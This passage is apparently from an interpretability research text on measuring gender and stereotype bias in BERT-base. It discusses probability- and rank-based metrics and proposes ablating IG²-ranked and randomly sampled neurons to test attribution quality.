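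Their measures are also useful for studying bias. They record the answer's probability, its log probability and the reciprocal of its rank among all words. If an ablation lowers the probability of "she" from 60% to 40% but "she" is still the most likely word, its rank is unchanged, and a model that always picks the most likely word would still answer "she". Similarly, in Veloso and Schütze's experiment on StereoSet, zeroing the top ten neurons lowered the average probability of the stereotyped completion by 1.2 points, but the share of stereotyped choices stayed at 65.4%.

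Sampling neurons would make it practical to measure how well IG² scores correlate with ablation effects in BERT-base. A researcher could ablate the top 100 neurons and another 200 chosen at random, one at a time, on all 1,700 prompts for one demographic pair and type of adjective. This takes 510,000 runs, less than 1% of the number needed for every neuron. The researcher could then use the random neurons to check whether IG² misses important ones, and the correlation within the top 100 to check whether higher-ranked neurons have larger effects.

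For a layer path, the correlation would measure how much interactions between neurons distort the ranking. Repeating the ablations with average and counterfactual activations instead of zero would then show whether the top-ranked neurons depend on that choice.
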